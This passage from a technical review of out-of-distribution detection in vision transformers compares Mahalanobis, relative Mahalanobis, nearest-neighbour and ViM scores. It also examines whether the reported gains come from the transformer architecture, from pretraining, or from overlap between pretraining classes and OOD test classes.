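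The term that cancels carries much of the information a detector needs. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and two equally common classes have means −1 and +1 and variance 1. At $h = 1$, the probability of the second class is 88%. At $h = 10$, it is above 99.9999%, but the squared distance to the nearest mean has grown from 0 to 81. Softmax confidence in the class is therefore higher at the second point, even though that point is an extreme outlier by Mahalanobis distance.

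Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also fit embeddings of many other shapes. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they classified test images by nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of softmax. This supports using the class means and covariance matrix to tell known classes apart, but it hardly tests how density falls off far from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that its embeddings failed a formal test of normality. Koner and colleagues argue that layer normalisation makes a transformer's embeddings normally distributed, but it fixes the mean and variance of the 768 numbers within one embedding, which does not determine how embeddings vary from image to image.

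A detector can still work when the Gaussian assumption is wrong, because its cut-off comes from held-out ID images rather than from the Gaussian formula. The distances only have to rank images usefully, which means OOD images should tend to score higher than ID images.

### One covariance matrix or one per class

The algorithm printed in Koner and colleagues' OODformer paper replaces the shared covariance $\Sigma$ with a separate $\Sigma_c$ for each class. This allows a class whose members look very different to have a wider cloud of embeddings than one whose members look alike, but it needs far more data.

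CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a ViT-B/16 embedding has 768 dimensions. Once the class mean is subtracted, 500 embeddings can vary in at most 499 independent directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 269 or more, so inverting the class's covariance matrix would mean dividing by zero. Pooling the classes solves this because all 50,000 training images contribute to one matrix.

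There are two common ways to handle a covariance matrix that has no inverse. One is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction. The score then depends heavily on the choice of $\lambda$, because a new photograph of a known class will usually vary slightly in directions where the class's 500 training images did not. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a deviation of 0.5 in one such direction adds 25 to the squared distance. The other way is to use the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the zero-variance directions, so an unfamiliar image that differs only in those directions gets no extra distance. *Igeood* (2022) uses the pseudo-inverse when it reimplements the detector of Lee and colleagues, because the covariance matrix often lacks full rank.

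The OODformer results on CIFAR-100 must therefore depend on a step missing from the printed formula, such as pooling, a pseudo-inverse or an added constant. Fort and colleagues include the shared matrix in the published formula for their ViT detector. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so the shortage does not arise there.

Even a pooled covariance matrix is not strictly invertible for a standard ViT. Before the final layer normalisation applies its learned scale and shift, the 768 numbers in each embedding sum to zero. The scale and shift change this constraint but don't remove it, so every embedding lies in the same 767-dimensional hyperplane, and the variance perpendicular to it is zero however many images contribute. A plain inverse risks dividing by rounding error, but a pseudo-inverse does no harm here because no image of any kind can produce an embedding outside the hyperplane.

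Sharing one covariance matrix also keeps widely scattered classes from seeming close to almost every image. With a separate matrix per class, distance is measured relative to each class's spread, so a widely scattered class can give the smallest distance even for unrelated images. The full Gaussian density corrects for this with a term that penalises wide spread, but the printed distance omits it. With a shared matrix, that term is the same for every class, so omitting it doesn't affect the comparison.

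Using one pooled covariance matrix assumes that every class has the same shape in embedding space. If trucks vary mostly in colour and frogs mostly in pose, the pooled matrix describes neither class well. The choice of matrix can make a large difference. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusting the covariance raised the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8% with a ResNet-18.

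### Euclidean and cosine distance

Replacing $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix gives Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. This avoids inverting $\Sigma$, but it weights every direction equally. In the two-number example, it would rank (3, 0) as the more anomalous point.

Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \max_c \frac{h^\top \mu_c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert \mu_c \rVert}.$$

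Cosine distance ignores an embedding's length. This suits models in which direction identifies the class and length varies for other reasons, but it misses any sign in the length that an input is unfamiliar. When Koner and colleagues compared cosine, Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance on a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, cosine performed almost as well as Mahalanobis, and Euclidean did somewhat worse.

Some detectors apply a softmax to an image's cosine similarities to all the classes, a variant that *In or Out?* includes in its comparison. Softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, so an image with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to three classes gets the same score as one with 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0.

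### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from hundreds of directions, so it can miss a difference that shows in only a few of them. If the Gaussian assumption held exactly in 768 dimensions, the squared distance from a familiar image to its own class mean would average 768, and 95% of familiar images would fall below about 834. An image that is eight standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in the rest would get 64 from the unusual direction and about 767 from the others, for a total near 831. A detector with its threshold at 834 would accept such an image about half the time.

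Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this kind of dilution in a CIFAR-100 model tested on CIFAR-10 images. They split the distance into contributions from the principal directions of $\Sigma$. The OOD images were clearly farther away than the ID images along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total, ID and OOD images had similar distances.

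Their remedy is to subtract a background distance:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \left[ (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) \right] - (h - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h - \mu_0).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the training embeddings, regardless of class. The score compares how well the embedding fits the Gaussian of the best-fitting class with how well it fits a single Gaussian for the whole training set. Along a direction in which all the class means coincide, the two Gaussians are the same, so their contributions cancel and only directions that separate the classes affect the score.

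Ren and colleagues tested relative Mahalanobis distance on artificial data in which ID and OOD points differed in one of many dimensions. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83%, and the relative version separated the two groups perfectly. On real images the benefit depends on the model, and the plain distance did slightly better on a ViT fine-tuned on either CIFAR dataset.

Because of this cancellation, the relative score can also miss images that are unusual only in directions that do not separate the classes. An image ten standard deviations out in such a direction adds 100 to both the class distance and the background distance, so the relative score doesn't change. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a Mahalanobis score fitted without class labels, the same quantity that the relative score subtracts, detected OOD images almost as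 well as the original class-based score. Ren and colleagues note that this earlier work mainly concerned far-OOD images, while theirs targets near-OOD. Subtracting the background distance makes sense when OOD images share most of their general features with the training set, but it can discard useful evidence when they do not.

### Nearest neighbours

A class mean represents its class poorly if the embeddings form several clusters or a curved band. Sun and colleagues instead compare each new embedding with individual training embeddings.

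"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" first divides every embedding by its length, $u = h / \lVert h \rVert$, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. It then scores a new image as $-r_k$, where $r_k$ is the Euclidean distance from the image's embedding to the $k$-th nearest training embedding. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first keeps one stray training image from making an unfamiliar image look familiar. The paper uses $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for the full ImageNet training set.

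The distance works as an estimate of density. If $k$ of the $n$ training embeddings lie within distance $r_k$ on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the density there is roughly

$$\hat{p}(u) \approx \frac{k}{n\,C\,r_k^{\,d-1}}$$

for some constant $C$, so a short distance means a crowded neighbourhood. This requires no particular shape. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under their density estimate, thresholding $r_k$ gives the best possible decision if OOD embeddings are equally likely to fall anywhere that ID embeddings are rare. The proof gives no protection against OOD images whose embeddings land in a crowded region.

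Dividing each embedding by its length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points on their ImageNet model, a ResNet-50. ID embeddings tend to be longer than OOD ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the relevant training embedding has length 10. A familiar image's embedding of length 10 at an angle of 60° to it is 10 units away, while an unfamiliar image's embedding of length 3 at 80° is slightly closer, at 9.9 units. After division by length, the distances are 1.00 and 1.29, so the familiar image is closer.

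On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 39.9% on Textures, against 70.5% for Mahalanobis distance, and also did better on the three other OOD sets. The size of that gap depends on more than the two scores, though. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured 25.2% for Mahalanobis distance on a slightly reduced version of Textures, also using a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet.

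### ViM: joining the embedding to the logits

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores don't use the classifier's weights, and the energy score uses only the logits. Wang and colleagues combine embeddings and logits in virtual-logit matching (ViM). ViM assumes that ID embeddings lie close to a flat, lower-dimensional subspace and that OOD embeddings lie farther from it.

ViM first moves the origin of the embedding space to $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the head's weight matrix. This removes the bias from the logits, or comes as near to that as possible when there are more classes than dimensions. ViM then finds the directions in which the shifted training embeddings are largest and keeps the top 512 of 768 for a ViT-B/16. The part of a new embedding outside this subspace is its residual,

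$$r(x) = RR^\top (h - o),$$

where the columns of $R$ are the 256 discarded directions. For embeddings with fewer than 768 numbers, such as those of the smallest DeiT transformers, *In or Out?* keeps half of the directions.

The length of the residual and the logits are on different scales, so ViM multiplies the length by a constant $\alpha$, the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The product becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class meaning "none of these", and its softmax probability is the OOD score:

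$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} + e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}.$$

Ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$, the scaled residual length minus the energy score. Suppose the average maximum logit is 10 and the average residual length is 2, so $\alpha = 5$. Two images have identical logits, so no score based on logits alone can separate them, and both have an energy score of 12. If their residuals have lengths 1.8 and 3, their virtual logits are 9 and 15, and their probabilities of "none of these" are about 5% and 95%.

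The combination helped most on BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. With BiT, the residual alone had an AUROC of 97.7% on Textures but only 76.8% on iNaturalist, whose plants require finer distinctions between classes. The energy score had 81.1% on Textures and 84.5% on iNaturalist, while ViM reached 98.9% and 89.3%. There was much less to gain on the ViT, where Mahalanobis distance averaged 96.0% over four OOD sets, the energy score 94.9% and ViM 96.2%.

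Part of the difference may come from the dimensions of the embeddings and logits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual as using information lost when the embedding is mapped to logits. BiT inevitably loses some information when it maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 logits, whereas a ViT-B/16 maps only 768 numbers to 1,000 logits and can in principle preserve all of them. Wang and colleagues point instead to the ViT's pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which left its scores close to saturated.

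### What each detector needs at run time

All of these detectors need training images to fit their statistics, but most do not need them afterward. The counts below are for CIFAR-100 and a 768-dimensional embedding.

| Detector | What it keeps | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or cosine | 100 class means | 77,000 |
| ViM | The 256 discarded directions, the new origin and $\alpha$ | 197,000 |
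| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 100 class means and one matrix | 667,000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus a background mean and matrix | 1.3 million |
| Nearest neighbours | All 50,000 training embeddings | 38 million |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | 100 class means and 100 matrices | 59 million |

For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, a nearest-neighbour detector on a ViT-B/16 would store roughly 4 gigabytes of embeddings at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the embeddings worked about as well as all of them, provided $k$ shrank in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

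A method's storage needs don't reliably predict its speed. On a ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence, 10.3 for nearest neighbours with the full training set, 7.0 with the 1% sample, and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. Wang and colleagues also describe Mahalanobis distance as computationally demanding, because it needs a separate calculation for each class. If the classes share a covariance matrix, a program can avoid much of this computation by applying the square root of $\Sigma^{-1}$ to the class means in advance and to each new embedding once. The Mahalanobis distances are then ordinary Euclidean distances between the transformed vectors. If each class has its own matrix, the new embedding has to be transformed separately for each class.

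## Did the early gains come from the transformer or from its pretraining?

Two papers from 2021 made vision transformers look far better at OOD detection than earlier convolutional networks. Both papers used transformers with large-scale pretraining, but many of the networks the transformers outperformed had none, so the main results don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the pretraining.

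Koner and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it on the ID dataset for 50 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy loss. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.1% on the transformer and 73.7% on a ResNet, while softmax confidence had 88.9% on the transformer and 69.3% on the ResNet. With the datasets swapped, the transformer again did better, with 98.6% against the ResNet's 87.8% on distance and 97.7% against 87.4% on softmax.

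Nearly all of the improvement over earlier detectors was on near-OOD images. The best earlier result that Koner and colleagues list for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is 78.3%, almost 18 points below their own. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN's house numbers, an earlier method had already reached 98.2%, and the transformer reached 98.3%.

Fort and colleagues got similar results. They also fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but without data augmentation, because they found that this gave better embeddings. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 95.53% for Mahalanobis distance and 91.89% for softmax confidence. The two separate implementations agree closely on distance, so a fluke is unlikely.

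### What the ResNet baseline was

Koner and colleagues name ResNet-50 as their default baseline. But in their main comparison, the distance results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet on three OOD sets (87.8%, 91.4% and 93.4%) are identical to those they list elsewhere for a ResNet-101 without pretraining. The main comparison therefore seems to be between a pretrained transformer and a ResNet trained from scratch.

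They also tested pretrained ResNets, but only with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. DeiT is a version of the ViT pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, with stronger data augmentation.

| Model | Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-101 | None | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 97.1% | 89.9% |
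| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| DeiT-T/16 | ImageNet | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The pretrained ResNet-101 scored only 2.3 points higher than the one without pretraining, and still trailed the ViT-B/16 by 8.5 points. Pretraining doesn't account for all of that gain, because the pretrained ResNets also received images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, and Koner and colleagues note that the larger size helped.

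The fairest comparison in the table is between DeiT-S and the pretrained ResNet-50. They are about the same size, both had ImageNet pretraining, and their accuracies are within half a point of each other, yet the transformer leads by 6.7 points in OOD detection. DeiT-T is more striking because it beats every ResNet with only 5 million parameters and accuracy no higher than that of the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. These results are real evidence that the architecture helps, although DeiT's training also used stronger augmentation.

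Koner and colleagues regard large-scale pretraining as a precondition for most transformer architectures, so they never trained one from scratch, and the table includes only pretrained transformers. Their results can show that a pretrained transformer beats a pretrained ResNet, but not how well a transformer would detect out-of-distribution inputs without pretraining.

### Is attention the cause?

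Koner and colleagues credit self-attention for the gains. In their account, an object is a set of attributes, and each patch or group of patches carries one or more of them. The class token draws on every patch, so it can register which attributes occur together anywhere in the image. An OOD object has an unusual combination of attributes, which puts its embedding farther from every class mean. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels or features, and they argue that this built-in preference for local patterns is a handicap.

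Koner and colleagues write that their comparison with ResNet proves that global attention plays "the most crucial role". This claim goes well beyond what the comparison can support, because they never removed attention while keeping the rest of the model the same. Their direct evidence is the pair of attention maps for a truck and a mountain described earlier, together with two-dimensional plots of the embeddings. In the plots, the CIFAR-10 classes form compact clusters for both the ResNet-50 and the transformer, but only the transformer keeps OOD images well away from the clusters. The plots are useful, but they only illustrate the AUROC result.

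Fort and colleagues came closer to doing so. They tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches as a ViT does but has no attention. It combines information across patches using the same learned weights for every image, whereas attention computes weights from each image's content. They also tested two sizes of BiT, a family of large pretrained ResNets. All the models in this table were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set.

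| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ResNet-50 feeding a ViT-B/16 | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| BiT R50x1 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |

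The near-OOD gain does not require attention, since MLP-Mixer, which has none, is only 0.2 points behind the ViT on embedding distance and 1.7 behind on softmax confidence. A model that uses convolution can also achieve it, since the best result comes from a hybrid that puts a convolutional network in front of the transformer. Accuracy can't explain the ranking, because the larger BiT classifies CIFAR-100 slightly better than the ViT but is still 5.4 points behind on embedding distance.

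The gains may still come from attention in a weaker sense, as one of several ways to combine information from the whole image. MLP-Mixer also lets every patch affect every other patch within a single layer, and it lacks convolution's local preference. The table isn't enough to confirm this explanation, because BiT differs from the other two models in its training recipe as well as its layers.

Fort and colleagues read the results as further evidence that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than BiT. However, they list none of these models without pretraining, so the size of the benefit to each is unknown.

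Comparing the two 2021 papers gives a rough estimate. Their distance AUROCs for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 are close enough (98.6% and 98.42%) to make the comparison tolerable. Distance got 87.5% on a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, 89.9% with ImageNet pretraining, and 95.52% on BiT R50x1, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. A convolutional network with the larger pretraining set thus makes up about 8 of the 11 points between the scratch-trained ResNet and the ViT. With softmax confidence, BiT R50x1 got 85.87%, slightly below the 87.4% of Koner and colleagues' ResNet, while the ViT got 97.68%. The training set-ups differ, so a gap of one or two points means little, but these results suggest that large-scale pretraining improved the convolutional network's embeddings much more than its softmax scores.

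Two years later, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) made a better-matched comparison in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-S, which has a similar number of parameters, after pretraining both with labels on ImageNet-1k. They froze each network and trained only a new final layer (linear probing). With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75.68% on the transformer and 73.88% on the ResNet. With the datasets swapped, it was 90.67% and 88.31%. The transformer led by about 2 points in each case, compared with the 19.6 and 10.3 points that Koner and colleagues had found.

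This large reduction suggests that much of the original softmax gap came from unequal pretraining. It isn't decisive, since both 2021 papers fine-tuned the whole network, which may help a transformer more than a ResNet. Miyai and colleagues' comparison also leaves out Mahalanobis distance, the score that did best in 2021.

### Pretraining with and without labels

ImageNet-21k pretraining supplies both images and labels. To find out how much the labels matter, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO transformer, whose pretraining uses no labels. It reached an AUROC of 88.78% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 95.53% for the supervised ViT. The DINO model was also less accurate after fine-tuning, so they stopped fine-tuning the supervised model early, at about the same accuracy. It still reached an AUROC of 93.05%.

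About 2.5 points of the 6.8-point gap therefore disappear when accuracy is matched, and 4.3 remain. Fort and colleagues attribute the remainder to supervision during pretraining, but the pretraining data may also have differed. They describe the DINO model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whereas Miyai and colleagues, who used a smaller DINO model from the same 2021 work, say it was pretrained on ImageNet-1k. If the larger model was also pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, the 4.3 points reflect a smaller dataset as well as the missing labels.

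DINO, which was pretrained without labels, beat the previous record of about 85% that Fort and colleagues cite for this task. Supervised pretraining helped but was not needed to beat that record.

### Unknown classes the network has already seen

A more basic objection is that these models may have already seen the classes that an OOD test treats as unknown, since ImageNet-21k includes many of them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that the test then becomes a question of "how much does it remember from pretraining".

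The survey includes a small experiment on SVHN and MNIST, digit datasets far from the pretraining data. With six randomly chosen digits treated as known and the other four as unknown, a pretrained ViT-B/16 did worse than several methods trained from scratch. This fits the objection, but digits look so unlike most photographs that the ViT may have had poor features for them. That would explain the result regardless of which classes it saw in pretraining.

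Another experiment by Fort and colleagues suggests that the embeddings contain information about the supposedly unknown classes. They trained a linear classifier on the ViT's embeddings to recognize both the CIFAR-100 (ID) and CIFAR-10 (OOD) classes, and scored each image by the total probability the classifier gave to the ID classes. One labelled image per OOD class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.46%. A linear classifier could hardly learn to recognize frogs from one image unless the embeddings already grouped frogs together. That grouping probably comes from pretraining, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

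Miyai and colleagues tested whether such familiarity helps or hurts, using models pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their familiar OOD images were held-out photographs from ImageNet classes, collected in ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, with any class that overlapped with the ID set removed. Their less familiar OOD images came from low-resolution sets, including the other CIFAR dataset and iSUN, a set of scenes. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence with CIFAR-100 as ID. MoCo v2, like DINO, pretrains without labels.

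| Model and pretraining | CIFAR-10 | iSUN | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.68% | 75.20% | 89.54% | 90.78% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 73.29% | 78.24% | 56.62% | 63.97% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.88% | 73.77% | 79.98% | 81.42% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.22% | 68.01% | 49.23% | 53.85% |

The familiar images were the easiest to detect after labelled pretraining but the hardest after pretraining without labels, when detection fell close to chance. The DINO model, which was pretrained without labels, was still slightly more accurate at classifying CIFAR-100 than the supervised one. The same difference appears in both architectures, which suggests that it comes from the pretraining method rather than from anything specific to transformers.

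Their explanation is that supervised pretraining pulls images of one class together. A class that later counts as OOD then stays tightly clustered, away from the regions that the new final layer confidently assigns to its own classes. Pretraining without labels doesn't do this, so images of an OOD class scatter, and some land inside those regions. Replacing the softmax score with another classifier-based score mostly didn't help. On the MoCo v2 network, the energy score fell to 34.94%, meaning that OOD images scored as more familiar than ID ones about two-thirds of the time.

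CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, had the same weakness. Miyai and colleagues compared it with a supervised network. Both models used a ViT-B/16, and CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset. CLIP classified images more accurately (82.39% against 80.32%), but its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was only 68.04%, compared with 93.42% for the supervised network.

The supervised ViT-B/16 in that comparison gives the best indication of how much overlap helps. It scored 93.42% and 95.08% on the two sets of ImageNet classes, but only 81.75% to 84.78% on photographs of plants, places and scenes from outside those classes. All of these are natural photographs, so image quality probably doesn't explain the gap of about 10 points. The models behind the headline results of 2021 were pretrained with labels on far more classes, so overlap may well have helped them too.

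Miyai and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the classifier and measure nearest-neighbour distance in the frozen embeddings. For the DINO transformer with CIFAR-100 as ID, this raised the AUROC on ImageNet-30 from 56.62% to 100.00%. The perfect score is suspect because CIFAR images are blurry when enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels and ImageNet photographs are sharp, so a detector could separate them without recognising any object. Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs in 101 classes, is a fairer ID set. With it, nearest-neighbour distance still raised DINO's AUROC on ImageNet-20-O, but only from 94.73% to 97.89%. The supervised ViT-S barely changed, scoring 98.61% with softmax and 98.56% with nearest neighbours.

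### Larger comparisons of pretrained models

In 2023 researchers were still unsure what caused the advantage. *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (2023) found that a pretrained transformer beat a pretrained ResNet, and listed the type of model, the pretraining and the number of parameters as possible causes without choosing among them. Comparisons across hundreds of models have since made the cause clearer.

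Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1k classifiers in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They drew the OOD classes from ImageNet-21k and removed those that overlapped with ImageNet-1k, including broader and narrower versions of its classes. For each classifier, they averaged the softmax confidence on 150 images of every OOD class and used the averages to form 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from easiest to hardest, so that each classifier was tested on classes that were hard for it in particular. The tests used 50 further images per class.

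ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer, came first at every difficulty level. But only some ViT training recipes beat all other architectures, and those that fell short, including DeiT's, did so even when they used similar amounts of data. Being a transformer was therefore not enough, and Galil and colleagues say they could not identify what made the successful recipes work.

They also compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had ImageNet-21k pretraining, and found that the pretraining improved detection. The overlap problem affects this result directly, because the OOD classes came from ImageNet-21k and the pretrained model in each pair had trained on them. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, helped more than pretraining at most of the harder levels.

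Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a model will reject it. The viceroy, an ImageNet-21k class, is a butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet-1k class. All 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs, including the models whose pretraining data had a separate label for viceroys.

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, kept the architecture almost fixed and varied the training. They tested 296 ViT-B models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Before fine-tuning, 222 had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, and the rest had CLIP pretraining. The OOD images included NINCO's hand-checked photographs. The others were synthetic noise images, which any reliable detector should reject.

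On NINCO, the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 below 30% with Mahalanobis distance. With the maximum logit, models from the same group ranged from about 45% to 60%. For models that started from CLIP, Mahalanobis distance commonly had an FPR95 above 90%, and the maximum logit worked better. All of these models are transformers of nearly the same design, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

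The noise images show no object that a model could remember from pretraining. ImageNet-21k pretraining produced the strongest detectors on them too, so its benefit can't come entirely from having seen the OOD classes. With the maximum logit, every ViT-B/16 with this pretraining rejected the noise almost perfectly.

Mahalanobis distance was much less dependable on noise, and its results depended heavily on how the models were fine-tuned. For most ImageNet-21k checkpoints, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 gave an FPR95 near 0%. With a learning rate of 0.03, the FPR95 was never below 30% and often far higher, although some of these models were among the most accurate in the study. Müller and Hein suspect that smaller training steps preserve a useful arrangement of the embeddings that pretraining created. Fine-tuning was still necessary, because before it the best ImageNet-21k models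 had an FPR95 of roughly 40% on NINCO, and all of them failed on noise, with values from 40% to 90%.

Recent results show that more pretraining data can also help one signal and harm the other. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports the average FPR95 over five OOD sets for models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k. DeiT3 is a later version of DeiT with a revised training recipe.

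| Model | ImageNet-21k pretraining | Softmax | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | No | 56.5% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| ViT | Yes | 53.7% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| DeiT3 | No | 55.0% | 59.2% | 47.5% |
| DeiT3 | Yes | 56.7% | 64.3% | 37.0% |

Lower values are better, so the larger pretraining set helped the ViT on all three scores. For DeiT3, it improved nearest neighbours by more than 10 points but made softmax confidence and the maximum logit worse. For EVA02, another transformer family, nearest neighbours got slightly worse, from 40.6% to 42.3%. The gains were inconsistent even though one of the five OOD sets, SSB-hard, contains only classes from ImageNet-21k, which models pretrained on that dataset had already seen.

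Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, found the same split between ViT and DeiT3 using softmax confidence. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve with OOD images as the positive class, where chance was about 17.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k (ImageNet-22k in the paper) raised this area by 7.6 points for a small ViT and lowered it by 3.3 points for a small DeiT3. The DeiT3 models also differ in training epochs and augmentation, so the drop may not be due to the data. The two ViTs differ only in the data and total training time.

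Kuang and Wong mainly study quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, the models with the larger pretraining set lost more of their ability to detect OOD images. The ViT dropped by 15.0 points, compared with 9.5 for its ImageNet-1k counterpart. DeiT3 dropped by 19.2, compared with 12.0. The ViT's advantage from pretraining shrank to 2.1 points. They saw similar behaviour on ImageNet-O, where they had expected familiarity to help because the images come from ImageNet-22k. A benefit measured at full precision may therefore largely disappear when the model is compressed for deployment.

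### Detection with a frozen backbone

Fort and colleagues found in 2021 that pretraining alone was not enough for strong near-OOD detection. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k separated the CIFAR-100 classes from one another before fine-tuning, but it did not also give OOD images clearly larger distances until it was fine-tuned.

Newer backbones have nearly removed that difference. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested a frozen DINOv3, a 2025 successor to DINO, with detectors that used CIFAR-100 training images without labels. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the large DINOv3 model reached an AUROC of 94.3%. This is within two points of the fine-tuned transformers of 2021 and well above the 88.78% of the original DINO, which Fort and colleagues had fine-tuned with labels.

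The detector behind that figure, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the ID embeddings in about two minutes on one GPU. It then uses this model to estimate how steeply the density of embeddings changes around a new image and how sharply it curves, and flags images for which the combination is unusual compared with ID images. Barkley and colleagues compared it with a much simpler score, Mahalanobis distance fitted without class labels. On weaker backbones, each detector won on some datasets. With newer generations of DINO and larger DINOv3 models, both improved and the gap between them became negligible on average.

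They also reduced every image in these tests to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging it, so that an OOD image could not stand out merely by being sharper, a problem that affects Miyai and colleagues' CIFAR results.

All the vision models in this scaling comparison are transformers, so it shows that better pretraining helps them but not whether it would help a convolutional network equally. Overlap between the pretraining data and the out-of-distribution classes is also harder to avoid than it was with ImageNet-21k. A web-scale image collection almost certainly contains many aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. When a detector using DINOv3 embeddings flags a CIFAR-10 frog, it is detecting that the image differs from the CIFAR-100 training images, even though the embedding network was pretrained on many images of frogs.

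## Why does Mahalanobis distance work on some transformers and fail on others?

SwinV2-B is a transformer whose patches attend only to patches in the same local window. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, it classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but with Mahalanobis distance its FPR95 is 58.2% on NINCO, the hand-checked near-OOD set. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data is less accurate, at 84.5%, but its FPR95 is 31.3%. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) attributes the difference to the lengths of the embeddings.

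SwinV2's embeddings contain the information a detector needs. The maximum logit is computed from them, and its FPR95 on the same images is 38.6%, better than the ViT's 45.4%. The problem must therefore be how Mahalanobis distance uses the embeddings.

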